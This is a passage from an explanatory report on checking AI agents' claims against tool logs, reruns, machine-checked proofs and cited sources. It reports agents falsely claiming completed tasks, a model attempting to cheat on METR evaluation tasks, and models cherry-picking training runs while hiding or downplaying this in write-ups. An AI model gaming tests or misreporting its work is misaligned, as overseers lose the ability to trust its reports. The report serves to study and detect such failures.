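Basu gives an overall rate of 91 per cent, but the six groups are the same size, so the overall rate should be their average, which is 87.2 per cent. A breakdown of the same 1,200 errors by language averages 90.8 per cent. Basu also gives a rate of 94.2 per cent for one group of 200 errors. Catching 188 of them would give 94.0 per cent and catching 189 would give 94.5 per cent, so 94.2 per cent isn't possible unless Basu averaged several runs. The other five group rates have the same problem.

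Parts of Basu's bibliography also look unreliable. It credits AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, to Ruan and colleagues, whereas *Failure-Transparent Agents* credits Andriushchenko and colleagues. It is safer to check the works Basu cites than to rely on the descriptions of them. Maxwell describes NabaOS as software that doesn't compare an agent's text with receipts, but Basu presents that comparison as its main function. Until someone else repeats the tests, the results are best treated as a sign of which errors receipts can catch, and real errors may be subtler than the ones inserted for the tests.

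Maxwell's epistemic-guard checks only claims by the agent that it has changed something, such as "I have updated the database". A small language model picks out the sentences that make these claims. Ordinary code then looks for a receipt of a successful call with the same kind of action and the same target.

On a fixed set of 250 replies, epistemic-guard was right 93.2 per cent of the time. On 60 replies from agents using live tools, many of which Maxwell had deliberately made fail, its accuracy fell to 76.67 per cent. It caught 25 of the 26 replies with unfounded claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 38.24 per cent. Results on the fixed set predicted this performance poorly, partly because 100 of its replies came from chats with no tools.

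Six of the false alarms involved tools with names the software didn't recognise. The other seven came from sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed", which the software split at the comma, so it treated honest reports of failure as false claims of success. An organisation that rewarded agents for avoiding flags could discourage the disclosures it needs. The receipts still helped, since accuracy on the live replies was only 58.33 per cent without them.

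### Asking an AI judge whether the agent succeeded

A simpler approach is to give a language model the whole log and ask whether the agent completed its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on customer-service agents, using the final state of the database to determine whether each task had been completed. The agent claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed tasks, for example by confirming a refund that didn't exist.

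Advani tried five AI judges with several sets of instructions. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the work was complete. A much simpler program, trained to recognise word patterns in sessions that succeeded and sessions that falsely reported success, scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani recommends such programs for choosing which sessions to review. The programs don't identify the false claim, so a person still has to compare the report with the record.

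Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a similar problem with a model that matched claims to log entries. The model marked 66 of 99 claims as supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's results.

Both studies used older or smaller models than FaithDetector did, so newer judge models may do better. But the FaithDetector baseline used GPT-6 Astra and still missed about 40 per cent of unfaithful claims. It is safer to let ordinary software establish simple facts, such as which files the agent opened, and then ask the model about one claim at a time.

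### How often a flag is right

A checker that catches nearly every bad report can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of reports that are bad before anyone checks them:

```
share of flags that are right =
    (recall × bad share) /
    (recall × bad share + false-alarm rate × good share)
```

Recall is the share of bad reports that the checker catches. In epistemic-guard's live test, recall was 96.15 per cent and the false-alarm rate was 38.24 per cent. If those rates held for 1,000 new reports, the results would be as follows:

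| Bad reports among the 1,000 | Bad reports flagged | Good reports flagged | Flags that are right | Bad reports not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 96 | 344 | 22% | 4 |
| 400 (40%) | 385 | 229 | 63% | 15 |

When 10 per cent of reports are bad, almost four out of five flags are false alarms. The software is still useful for clearing reports, because only 4 of the 560 unflagged reports would be bad. A reviewer could check the 440 flagged reports by hand and save more than half the work. Rejecting every flagged report automatically would throw away 344 good ones.

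These figures are rough. The live test included only 34 sound replies, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 55 per cent. Yang and colleagues' 37 per cent isn't a suitable base rate for this software, since it includes errors that epistemic-guard doesn't check for, such as faulty explanations. An organisation can estimate its own base rate by checking a random sample of reports by hand, including some that the software didn't flag.

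### When the record misleads the checker

All these methods assume that the tool's output fairly represents what the tool did. In the archive Jeffries studied, a date search returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920. An agent that reported the total for that year as 20 would be wrong, but its report would match the log.

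Jeffries tested whether AI verifiers would catch errors of this kind. Three verifiers each judged 30 false answers twice, once alongside the tool's misleading output and once alongside a corrected version that disclosed limits and estimates. They accepted all the false answers with the misleading wording and rejected them all with the corrected wording. In ten further cases, where agents could confuse document numbers with the numbers of scanned pages, the verifiers accepted almost half of the false answers even with corrected wording.

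The verifiers' verdicts also depended on the question they were asked. In another test, they judged false answers that agents had actually written. Even when Jeffries supplied the missing facts, the verifiers accepted 61 per cent of the answers if asked only whether each was supported. With those facts, they rejected every answer when asked whether it was correct. For an important count or a claim that nothing exists, a checker should therefore find out what limits the tool applies, or query the database directly.

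A report that accurately records a wrong result is still wrong, as with the laboratory's badly adjusted instrument. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) notes that errors in the underlying sources can reach agents as plausible tool results, and comparing the report with the log won't reveal them.

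## Rerunning calculations, experiments and proofs

A checker can rerun a calculation and compare the result with the one in the log. NabaOS does this for agents whose individual tool calls it can't observe. Basu describes software that repeats the agent's arithmetic, code or data conversion and compares the results. This method suits deterministic work, which always gives the same output from the same input. Experiments that involve random numbers or language models often give slightly different results each time, so the checker must first decide how large a difference to accept.

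### Three standards of reproduction

A checker can ask for bit-for-bit identical output, agreement within a stated tolerance, or the same conclusion from a fresh implementation or new data. Suppose the water agent reported an average lead level of 4.00 micrograms per litre and concluded that the average was below 10.

| Standard | Test | What a match rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
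| Identical bits | The original code and data produce a file with the same hash | An invented or mistyped output | The code and the data |
| Stated tolerance | The original code and data give an average within 0.05 of 4.00 | A reported figure that is off by more than 0.05 | The code and the data |
| Same conclusion, fresh implementation | A second programmer, who hasn't seen the code, also gets an average below 10 | A bug that only the original code contains | The data, and any misunderstanding both programmers share |
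| Same conclusion, new data | New water samples also average below 10 | A fluke or fault confined to the original samples | Faults common to both sets of samples |

Checking that a rerun matches the reported output bit for bit is the strictest test of whether that output came from the stated code and data, but it can fail for harmless reasons. For example, a program that writes the current time into its output produces a different file on each run. The checker can remove the time before hashing the files, or compare only the figures.

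The checker should choose the tolerance before the rerun, because almost any result looks close enough to someone who wants it to match. A reasonable tolerance depends on how the report uses the number. An error of 0.05 would not change a conclusion that the average is below 10, but it could reverse a conclusion that one district's water is cleaner than another's.

A checker who reimplements an analysis learns little about whether the original agent did the work. A competent second analysis would support an answer of 4 equally whether the agent calculated it or guessed it without opening the spreadsheet. A checker who suspects that a result was made up should rerun the original code, but having someone write new code is better for deciding whether to rely on the conclusion.

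### What to save for a rerun

Whoever runs the agent should save the following while the work is in progress, since some of it is impossible to recover later:

- the code, including short programs that the agent wrote and ran once
- a copy of the data as the agent received them, with a hash
- the versions of all the software, and the type of processor if a language model ran locally
- the settings, which for a language model include its exact version, the full prompt, the available tools and the sampling method
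- the random seeds, which are the starting values that make a program produce the same series of "random" numbers again
- the rule for scoring the results
- a list of every run, including failed and discarded ones

Published results often omit much of the information needed to rerun them. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers publish coding scores with very little information about prompts, tools, sampling or the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. By published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at coding than GPT-6 and far better than Fable 5.1. Marie doubts this, but nobody can rerun the tests on equal terms without the settings.

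The scoring rule is easy to overlook and can matter more than anything else on the list. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol had tried to cheat on some of the tasks. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures "a robust measurement". All three came from the same runs, so a checker who had every file except the scoring rule could be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

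Maxwell's tests of epistemic-guard are a good example of what to keep for a rerun. Maxwell published the scripts and linked every reported number to the hashes of its input files. The 250 test replies are a fixed version of a public data set, dated 14 November 2026, and the paper gives the version of the model weights used with them. If a rerun gives a different score, the checker can at least rule out a change in the data or the weights.

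### When a tool queries live data

An agent that repeats a query to a live database an hour later may get a different answer. If a laboratory adds ten readings in August, rerunning a July query in September could return an average of 4.3 where the report gives 4.0. The report was right in July, so the checker shouldn't record the difference as an arithmetic error.

The remedy is to save the complete response along with the query and the time. The checker can then make two separate tests:

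1. Run the agent's calculation on the saved response. If the result is 4.0, the calculation was right.
2. Send the same query again. If the result is now 4.3, compare the new response with the saved one to find out which readings have changed.

If nobody saved the response, the checker can ask the laboratory for the database as it stood in July. Some databases keep old versions and can answer a query as of a past date. If the tool receipt contains a hash of the response, the checker can use it to confirm whether the recovered copy is the right one. Without any copy, the checker can fairly conclude only that nobody can reproduce the figure, not that it is false.

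### Why the same prompt can give different text

Users can turn off a language model's random sampling, usually by changing the temperature setting to zero, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Even then, the text can vary from run to run.

Part of the cause is the way computers round. Most store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the total. In the usual double-precision format:

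```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A model adds up millions of such numbers for each token. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two have almost equal scores. The model then continues from a different text, so the two versions can become very different.

The order of the additions changes because a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the software may divide the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer at a busy time than at night.

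For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the temperature at zero, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City".

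The researchers then rewrote the parts of the software that depended on batch size so that each sum always ran in the same order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new software and 26 seconds with the standard version. Taking about 60 per cent longer is acceptable for an audit but a major drawback for a service with millions of users.

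Solberg's Sable also avoids the problem by using whole-number arithmetic, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. Customers can use either method only if their provider offers it.

The log contains the model's text and tool calls, so for most reports the checker can rerun the calculation from the log without running the model again. Running the model again matters when the report is about the model itself, for example when it gives the model's test score.

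### A score of 78 per cent and a rerun of 74

Suppose a report states that a model answered 78 per cent of 500 test questions correctly (390 answers), and a rerun gives 74 per cent (370 answers). The 20-answer gap may look like evidence that someone inflated the first score.

The simplest test treats the two runs as independent samples, as if each had used its own 500 questions. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

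```
√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) = 0.027
```

The gap of 4 percentage points is about 1.5 times its standard error of 2.7 points. If the two runs had the same underlying success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14 per cent of the time. The result doesn't show misreporting, but it also doesn't show that the first score was right, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 9 points.

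This test wastes information because both runs used the same questions. Much of the variation it allows for comes from differences in question difficulty, which affect both runs and so can't have caused the gap. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. If only chance separates the runs, these questions should split about evenly between them. McNemar's test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

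Two very different sets of answers could lie behind the same pair of scores:

| Right only in the original run | Right only in the rerun | Gap | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | About 16% |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | About 0.03% |

In the first row, the model's answers change a lot from run to run, and the gap is well within the usual variation. In the second, the answers are mostly stable and nearly all the changes go in one direction, so the cause is probably not chance. It could be misreporting, but a new model version, a different prompt or a corrected answer key would have the same effect. Pairing also gives the checker 30 questions to read, which may reveal the cause.

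The benefit can be large. On Maxwell's 60 live replies, epistemic-guard judged 46 correctly with receipts and 35 without them. An independent-samples test gives a probability of about 3 per cent that a gap this large would arise by chance. Maxwell reported 0.1 per cent, using the exact version of McNemar's test. A gap of 11 replies gives that value only if the receipts corrected 11 verdicts and made no correct verdict wrong.

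All of this requires the answer to each question, but many reports give only the total. A checker who can get only the two percentages can run only the weaker test, and should ask for the individual answers before making an accusation. Several reruns are better than one because they show how much the score normally varies.

### Write-ups of AI experiments

The clearest evidence that experiments reported by AI need rerunning comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Owen and Bye gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper by humans that neither model had seen.

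Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of it on a generous reading, but also slowed training. The figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted parts of the method. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models reported more than this. They had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the ones that happened to score well. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

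The earlier example shows why this works. Suppose a method's true success rate is 74 per cent and someone tests it on ten separate sets of 500 questions. The chance that at least one set gives 78 per cent or more is about one in five. An agent that reports only that set misleads readers about the method, even though the score is real.

Rerunning the best-scoring checkpoint on the same test may well give the same score, so it wouldn't reveal that other runs were discarded. A checker needs to train the model afresh with several new seeds and report all the results, or find the discarded runs in the log. The list of runs therefore belongs with the saved files.

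Rerunning the experiments would not reveal some of the overstatement, because it was in the description. The claim of novelty would be wrong even if the numbers were perfectly reproducible. Owen and Bye write that neither account was directly untrue. But both accounts barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on, and they explained the new mechanisms in detail even though these had little effect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the method in its account, though it had searched the code for "SDPO" while working.

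Working code isn't enough to make an experiment convincing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

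Scores that companies publish for their own models have held up better. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its results with the developers' figures. Most of the scores agreed closely, and systematic overestimates were rare. GPQA has fixed questions and a standard scoring method, and the developers knew that others could rerun it. An agent's one-off experiment has none of these safeguards, so the accuracy of developers' GPQA scores is a poor reason to trust the agent's write-up.

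### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs allow the strongest kind of rerun. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on sampling or on how patiently someone reads the proof, and anyone can repeat the check on their own computer.

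A checker still has work to do after Lean accepts the file:

1. Run Lean on the published file, with the stated versions of Lean and its libraries.
2. List the axioms (unproved assumptions) that the theorem relies on. Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", and any such gap shows up in this list.
3. Read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and compare them with the sentence in the report.

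The third step needs a person who understands both versions. Suppose a report claims to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean file defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is then trivial, and Lean will rightly accept the proof. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch expects people to find some bugs in Lean, but is more concerned that it may verify a different theorem from the one intended.

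The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 illustrates this comparison. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a logical formula. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". Trying all the choices for n variables takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis held that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps.

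OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on 26 October, with a Lean proof. According to Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time for a formula with n variables and m clauses is:

```
(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))
```

The first factor grows too slowly to matter here. In the second, log log n / √(log n) replaces c. This ratio shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, which refutes the hypothesis. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden by the O, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables.

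Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm that achieves the stated bound tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Szeider also published a short script that reproduces these thresholds in exact integer arithmetic, so anyone who reruns it should get identical results.

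Szeider also compared the Lean statement with the paper. It correctly states the intended result, but with a weaker time bound that is still low enough to refute the hypothesis. So a report about the discovery could cite the same Lean proof for several claims and be right about only one:

| Claim in a report | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false." | Correct. The Lean proof establishes it. |
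| "Lean verified the time bound in the paper's main theorem." | Wrong. The bound in the Lean proof is slightly weaker. |
| "Computers can now solve large 3-SAT problems much faster." | Wrong. On any formula that fits in a computer, the algorithm tries every possibility. |
| "Results that assumed the hypothesis are now false." | Wrong. They have lost that support, but may still be true. |
| "The travelling salesman problem has a faster algorithm too." | Wrong. Converting it to 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. |

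Mathematicians also reached the conclusion in other ways. Anthropic released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simpler refutation. Like a fresh implementation of a calculation, each of these can be followed without relying on OpenAI's Lean file.

A Lean check may also leave the written proof unverified. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a formal proof corresponds to a written one. The formal proof must adequately represent the original theorem, and it must track the steps of the original argument. The first condition is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but the claim "Lean verified our proof" requires both.

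AI translation makes the second condition easy to miss. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes giving GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asking for the same argument in Lean. The model silently repaired the mistake and returned a correct proof that compiled. Given a different theorem with a sound proof, it produced a valid Lean proof that used another argument. In both cases Lean correctly verified the theorem but did not check the proof the user had supplied.

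The paper also identifies mistranslations in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Such a mismatch doesn't make the formal theorem false, but it means people still have to check the written argument themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published paper and Lean code narrowed the claim in ways the original announcement had not. A checker should therefore start from the formal statement, then compare the written argument and the announcement with it.

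### Errors that survive a rerun

Rerunning a proof or program can reproduce its mistakes. Lean will accept a valid proof of a badly stated theorem every time someone runs it. If the water agent's program averages the wrong column, it will return 40 on every run, including on the regulator's computer, and the outputs can all have the same hash. A successful rerun may even do harm if the regulator then stops checking for errors.

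Test scores have the same weakness when the test itself is faulty. If an answer key marks a wrong answer as right, a model that gives that answer will get credit on every rerun. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise Epoch AI's reviews of eight benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The reviewers rated one as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

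A second programmer working from a written description will probably choose the right data column if the description identifies it. Asking the same model to write the program again is a weaker test, because the model may misread an ambiguous column heading in the same way. If the laboratory's instrument was miscalibrated, even correct code will reproduce the error, so the checker needs measurements from an independent source.

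## Checking claims against the sources they cite

Many claims in a report come from something the agent read, so there is no calculation to rerun. If the water report states that soft water dissolves more lead from pipes and cites a journal article, someone has to open the article. A checker can put four questions to any citation, each harder than the one before:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it concern the subject of the claim?
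3. Does it support the exact sentence?
4. Is it fit to be relied on for this purpose?

Readers tend to stop checking citations early. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, points out that the way chatbots usually display citations often shows only whether a source exists, and sometimes doesn't show that either.

### One sentence taken through all four tests

Suppose an AI-written briefing for managers contains the sentence "AI research agents' citations become 42 per cent less accurate when the agents search more." The footnote leads to *Cited but Not Verified*, a 2026 paper by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC in the United States.

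The paper exists, with that title and those authors. It is also on the right subject, because the researchers measured how often the pages agents cite support the agents' sentences, and how this changed as the agents made more tool calls.

The cited source does not support the sentence as written. The researchers tested only two models, raising the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported their sentences fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent with GPT-5.4, and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. These falls of about 62 and 22 percentage points average 42. The briefing dropped the words "across two frontier models" and so presented an average of two very different results as a rule about research agents in general. A manager using Opus 4.6 would expect a fall almost twice as large as the one the researchers measured.

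The unit is also wrong. The average score fell from 79.3 to 37.3 per cent, a drop of 42 percentage points, or 53 per cent in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives "42%", so the agent may have copied the error from there. A supported version would be, "In a test of two models, the share of supported citations fell by an average of 42 percentage points when the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150."

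The paper gives the managers reasonable evidence that more searching can make citations worse, but it would be a poor basis for setting the search limit on a current agent, because newer models have replaced both models tested and a language model did the grading.

### Finding the source and confirming its subject

Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes fakes with correct formatting, plausible dates and the names of real researchers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in 2026. These rates count papers, so the share of individual references that are fake is probably much lower.

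The checker should search for the title in a library database or on the publisher's site, then compare the authors, year and identifier with those in the citation. A wrong detail doesn't prove that a model invented the source. According to CIDRAP, earlier reviews found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. The checker should therefore look for the source the writer probably meant, as GPTZero did with KPMG's endnotes.

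A failed download doesn't prove that a citation is fabricated. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited citations by agents answering biomedical questions. The first pass counted temporary refusals from busy databases as missing records, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold. Repeating the failed requests showed that only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers, or 0.7 per cent, were fabricated.

Reading the title and abstract is usually enough to confirm that a source is on the same subject as the claim. One model in Jeong's audit wrote that a vaccine's efficacy "remained ~91% against symptomatic COVID-19" and attached the identifier of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model had named the correct trial in its text, so the remedy is to replace the identifier and keep the claim.

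### Comparing the source with the exact sentence

The checker finds the relevant passage, puts it next to the report's sentence, and compares them part by part: who or what the researchers studied, how many, when, under what conditions and how certain they were. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, includes rules for AI judges that also suit people:

- Keep every condition, date, denominator and qualification.
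- If the source backs only one part of the sentence, record partial support.
- If you can't obtain the source, don't record a contradiction.
- Don't use another source to rescue the original citation.

The last rule keeps support apart from truth, since a reader who follows the footnote won't find evidence that is only in another article.

Small differences in wording can make a claim inaccurate. *NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI-written news, describes a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Experts had marked it true, and the error was found only in a second review. In medicine, omitting a qualification can change treatment. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* examined AI drafts of an update to a lymphoma guideline and found that Gemini often presented early-phase results as the standard of care.

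Some citations only give background, and these are harmless if the sentence doesn't present them as evidence. For *ATTRICITE* (2026), reviewers labelled 100 citations and found that 68 directly supported the passage, five partly supported it, 20 only gave background, six were merely related and one was unclear.

### Deciding whether the source is fit to be relied on

A cited page can exist, cover the right subject and support a claim word for word, yet still be worthless as evidence. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) describes, for example, how Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were factual.

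Propaganda can pass the same three tests. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covers chatbots that relay such material. A page from one of these outlets is good evidence of what the outlet published, but it does little to show that the events it describes happened.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests checking a study's design, its age, the people it covered and the authority of the institution behind it. A 2015 survey of lead pipes in Glasgow might be an excellent source about Glasgow in 2015 but a weak one for a decision about another city now, so the checker should write down what the source will be used for.

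### What the audits of research agents found

In the main part of their study, Onweller and colleagues gave research questions to 14 models with access to web search. Ordinary software extracted each sentence and its citation from the finished reports and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for six of the models:

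| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 per cent of citations supported their sentences. The paper calls this last measure factual accuracy, but it shows only whether the cited page supports the sentence.

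Two design choices probably lowered the scores. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to support. The judge also had to fail a citation whenever the verdict was uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

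The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. Some of its success rates, such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent, don't match any whole number out of 130. All the rates would fit 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30.

Jeong's audit covers three open-weight models working with ten biomedical research tools. An AI judge checked 4,649 real citations against the titles and abstracts of the cited papers. It rated 37.4 per cent as fully supporting the claim, 46.7 per cent as partly supporting it and 15.9 per cent as not supporting it. (One passage gives the partial share as 28.1 per cent, but then the three shares would not total 100 per cent.) A second AI judge put the share without support at 10.6 per cent. People without medical training flagged fewer citations and agreed only weakly to moderately with the AI verdicts, so Jeong treats the 15.9 per cent figure as provisional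 until experts have checked it.

An audit's failure rate depends on how it treats partial support and whether it counts individual statements or whole answers. Counting partial support as failure would raise Jeong's failure rate from 15.9 to 62.6 per cent without changing any verdicts. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that about 30 per cent of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement without full support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reported citation accuracy of 78 to 94 per cent. Because audits can measure different things, scores from different audits should not be used to rank products.

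*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors start in three open-source systems in which some agents search, others write notes and a coordinating agent assembles the report. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 per cent of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0 per cent. The coordinating agent introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and about two thirds of those were citation errors, such as leaving a citation out.

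A checker should compare the report with the original page, because the agent may have made an error in its notes or introduced one later when writing the report.

### How automated claim checking works

Software can do a first pass over a long report:

1. Split the text into separate claims, leaving out material that nobody can verify, such as hypothetical examples.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
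3. Retrieve evidence. To test a citation, use only the cited source. To test whether the claim is true, search more widely.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

The usual starting point is *FActScore* (2023), which splits a text into "atomic facts", each with a single piece of information, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports:

```
score = supported claims / all claims in the text
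```

"The utility tested 300 homes in 2025 and found an average of 4" contains three such claims. If the source confirms the number of homes and the average but gives the year as 2024, the score is two out of three.

The score doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three further assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Equal weighting suits a biography better than a report written to support a decision, because a report with nine correct details and a false conclusion would score 90 per cent.

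*EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, stores evidence for reuse, and searches only when the model isn't confident enough to judge a claim from memory. This avoids repeated searches, but claims judged from memory aren't compared with any source, so software that checks citations should always open the cited page.

### What goes wrong when splitting loses context

Suppose the water report contains the sentences "Lead levels fell in districts with new pipes. They rose elsewhere." Splitting might produce the claim "They rose elsewhere", which nobody can check, or "Lead levels rose", which is wrong for districts with new pipes. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the remedy, decontextualisation, which restores the missing information so that the claim becomes "Lead levels rose in districts without new pipes."

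Current models usually split text into claims accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 such claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense without context. *TriQua* (2026), which records qualifiers along with each claim, reports qualifier error rates of 1.1 to 2.2 per cent, although AI judges counted the errors. Both tests included biographies, and a technical report full of conditions may be harder to split.

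The model that splits the report into claims may also correct the report's errors in the process. If the report gives a wrong date and the model knows the right one, it may write the right one into the claim. The claim then passes, and the error stays in the report. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found such substitutions in only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of claims under neutral instructions, and traced the problem to instructions that allow the model to make corrections. It didn't measure how many errors these substitutions hide. The instructions should tell the model to copy mistakes unchanged.

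Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes judges that accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. The judge also never checks a claim that the splitter drops. A simple safeguard is to require the splitter to extract at least one claim from every sentence or state why it skipped the sentence.

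### How often automated verdicts match human ones

The most serious mistake is to label an unsupported claim as supported, because nobody is then likely to check it again. *EAVer* uses the term "false support rate" for the share of unsupported claims that software mislabels this way.

*GANDR* (2026) tested software that checks claims in legal answers. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims without seeing the software's verdicts. The software flagged 87.5 per cent of the claims that the annotators questioned, and about 80 per cent of its flags were right. The annotators worked from the software's own list of claims, so the test couldn't count any that the software had left out when it split the answers into claims.

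Checking methods differ in which verdicts most need a second look. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared automatic labels with those of two people, using only the claims on which the two agreed. They confirmed 97 per cent of the "supported" labels from a method called VeriScore but only 65 per cent of the "unsupported" ones, so an editor who deleted everything VeriScore rejected would lose a good deal of sound material. When the software used Wikipedia as its evidence, people confirmed 76 per cent of "supported" labels and 78 per cent of "unsupported" ones, so both kinds needed review.

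Human verdicts are an imperfect standard. *Peerify* (2026) tested automatic labels on 300 claims from peer reviews, and they matched the human consensus on 90.3 per cent. The mismatches were mostly because the software had a slightly different threshold for partial support, which people also needed discussion to agree on. In *NewsBench*, experts judging news claims had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts true. In 60 per cent of them, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. Recording the exact passage behind each verdict makes such disagreements much easier to settle.

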